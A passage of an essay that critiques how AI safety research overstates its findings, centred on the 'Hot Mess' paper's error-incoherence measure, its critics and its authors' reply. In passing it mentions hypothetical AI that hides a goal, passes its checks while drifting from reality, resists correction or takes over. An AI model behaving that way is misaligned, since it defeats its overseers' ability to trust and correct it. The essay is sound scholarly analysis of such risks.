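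From their experiments, Hägele and colleagues predict a future in which "AIs sometimes cause industrial accidents" but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that should be running a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. None of the experiments involved anything like a power plant. The closest test used open-ended questions about risky situations. These questions have no single right answer, so the researchers couldn't calculate bias and measured only how much the answers varied.

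The measure can also be misleading about danger because it is a ratio. Here are two invented models:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 50% |
| Newer model | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 75% |

The newer model is more "incoherent" although its answers vary less. Hägele and colleagues chose to measure incoherence as a ratio so that it would describe what errors look like rather than how often they happen. But a reader who takes "incoherent" in its ordinary sense would think the newer model behaves more erratically.

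Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but argues that the governance conclusions don't follow from them. She is most worried about a model that stays consistent and passes its checks while its answers gradually stop matching reality. In her view, machine learning reviewers check whether the mathematics is right but aren't set up to check whether it supports the concepts a paper attaches to it.

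Kinne's criticism is strongest for open-ended work, which has no answer key. When a task has an answer key, the method would measure a model's consistent errors as bias. She also takes the paper to mean that organisations should prevent accidents "rather than" constrain misaligned goals. The paper's ethics statement is milder, suggesting more attention to accidents instead of defending "solely" against coherent malicious behaviour. Kinne has a stake in the question because she founded VeracIQ, a method for detecting the kind of drift she describes.

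Kinne expects the claim to appear in guidance documents and influence how organisations use AI, but she doesn't name a policy document that cites it. The case therefore shows how a claim could reach policy through people who never read the paper, but not that this has happened.

### The authors' reply

Critics on the forum LessWrong objected to Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper within weeks of its release. The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper switches between the technical and everyday meanings of "incoherence", and that its experiments can't support conclusions about superintelligent AI. In a reply, the paper's team agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications.

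Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, apologised for the blog post, which he said the team had put together much more hastily than the paper even though the post would probably have more readers. Hägele and colleagues revised the post to call the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, and added a paragraph explaining that the method needs tasks with well-defined right answers. They also changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in the paper, but kept the prediction about industrial accidents in its abstract.

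Sohl-Dickstein defends that prediction by arguing that trends measured in small systems have often continued in much larger ones, and that such measurements are a better guide to superintelligent AI than thought experiments. He also says that a deceptive AI with a hidden goal would fit the framework, because it would consistently produce an outcome its makers didn't want.

This is a fair reason to run the experiments, since nobody can yet test a superintelligent system. But a trend in the accuracy of exam answers may not carry over to accidents, which also depend on what the AI controls and who can stop it. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports that, before the experiments, Sohl-Dickstein already thought risks like industrial accidents were more likely than a single misaligned AI taking over. The prediction could still be right, but the new evidence for it is weaker than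 the abstract suggests.

### Is sound work discounted?

The forum paid little attention to the paper's most solid result, that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer. The LessWrong critic thought the team could have honestly reported that result alone. Most of the discussion was about the word "incoherence" and superintelligence. One commenter had read only the blog post. Another hadn't even skimmed the paper but strongly expected that its authors were "being bad at philosophy".

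This is what discounting would look like, but it is one discussion on a forum whose members follow these arguments closely. The cancer experiment is better evidence that overstatement can backfire, because clinicians rated the same trial as less rigorous when its abstract contained spin. They didn't rate other trials afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show that one exaggerated paper damages trust in the next.

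There are good reasons to suspect that the gap harms the credibility of safety research. After researchers broke many published defences against adversarial examples, it would be sensible to trust a new defence less until someone independent had attacked it. Other people's weak tests would then reduce trust even in a defence that its author had tested thoroughly. To measure this effect, researchers could show some reviewers an overstated safety paper and others a careful one, then have everyone rate the same sound paper.

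Candid authors may also be at a disadvantage. Stavrova and colleagues cite studies in which uncertain language made people trust scientific messages and their sources less. If that holds for machine learning, an author who writes "we don't know whether the improvement carries over to X-rays" could lose some readers to one who leaves it out. This is a reason for conferences to require such sentences from all authors.

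### What safety framing may have achieved

Some people would defend safety framing by arguing that it has drawn capable researchers and money to problems that would otherwise get little of either. *The Hot Mess of AI* is a small example. It came out of the first Anthropic Fellows Program, and its two lead authors also had positions at universities in Lausanne and Edinburgh, though we don't know what they would have worked on otherwise.

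Silva's count shows that the field has grown, but researchers who tracked earlier growth mostly credit other causes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assume that the wide use of deep learning caused part of it, and Juric and colleagues point to applications in transport, medicine and other areas.

Studies of grant applications give the argument some indirect support. Stavrova and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 11,500 biomedical applications in which those with more promotional language were more likely to be funded. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* found that funded proposals with more promotional language led to papers in journals with higher citation rates. These studies concern promotional language in general, and better projects may attract both enthusiasm and money.

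It's also unclear whether the attention went to neglected problems. In Juric and colleagues' data, interpretability drove most of the growth, while work on whether people can safely interrupt an AI got much less attention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the most papers on noise and outliers and the fewest on undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction. So up to 2023, much of the research labelled as safety was on problems that machine learning researchers had other reasons to study. Silva's figures suggest this has changed, because they cover only work on highly capable AI. But the growth in that work coincided with the spread of chatbots, which gave companies a commercial reason to make their models behave well.

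Interviews with researchers who moved into safety could help separate these causes, especially if interviewers asked what first drew them in and what they would have done instead. Even if safety framing proved effective at attracting researchers, authors could keep that benefit while stating what they tested. A researcher who comes to the field because of pneumonia or deceptive AI would probably want to know which experiments still need to be done.
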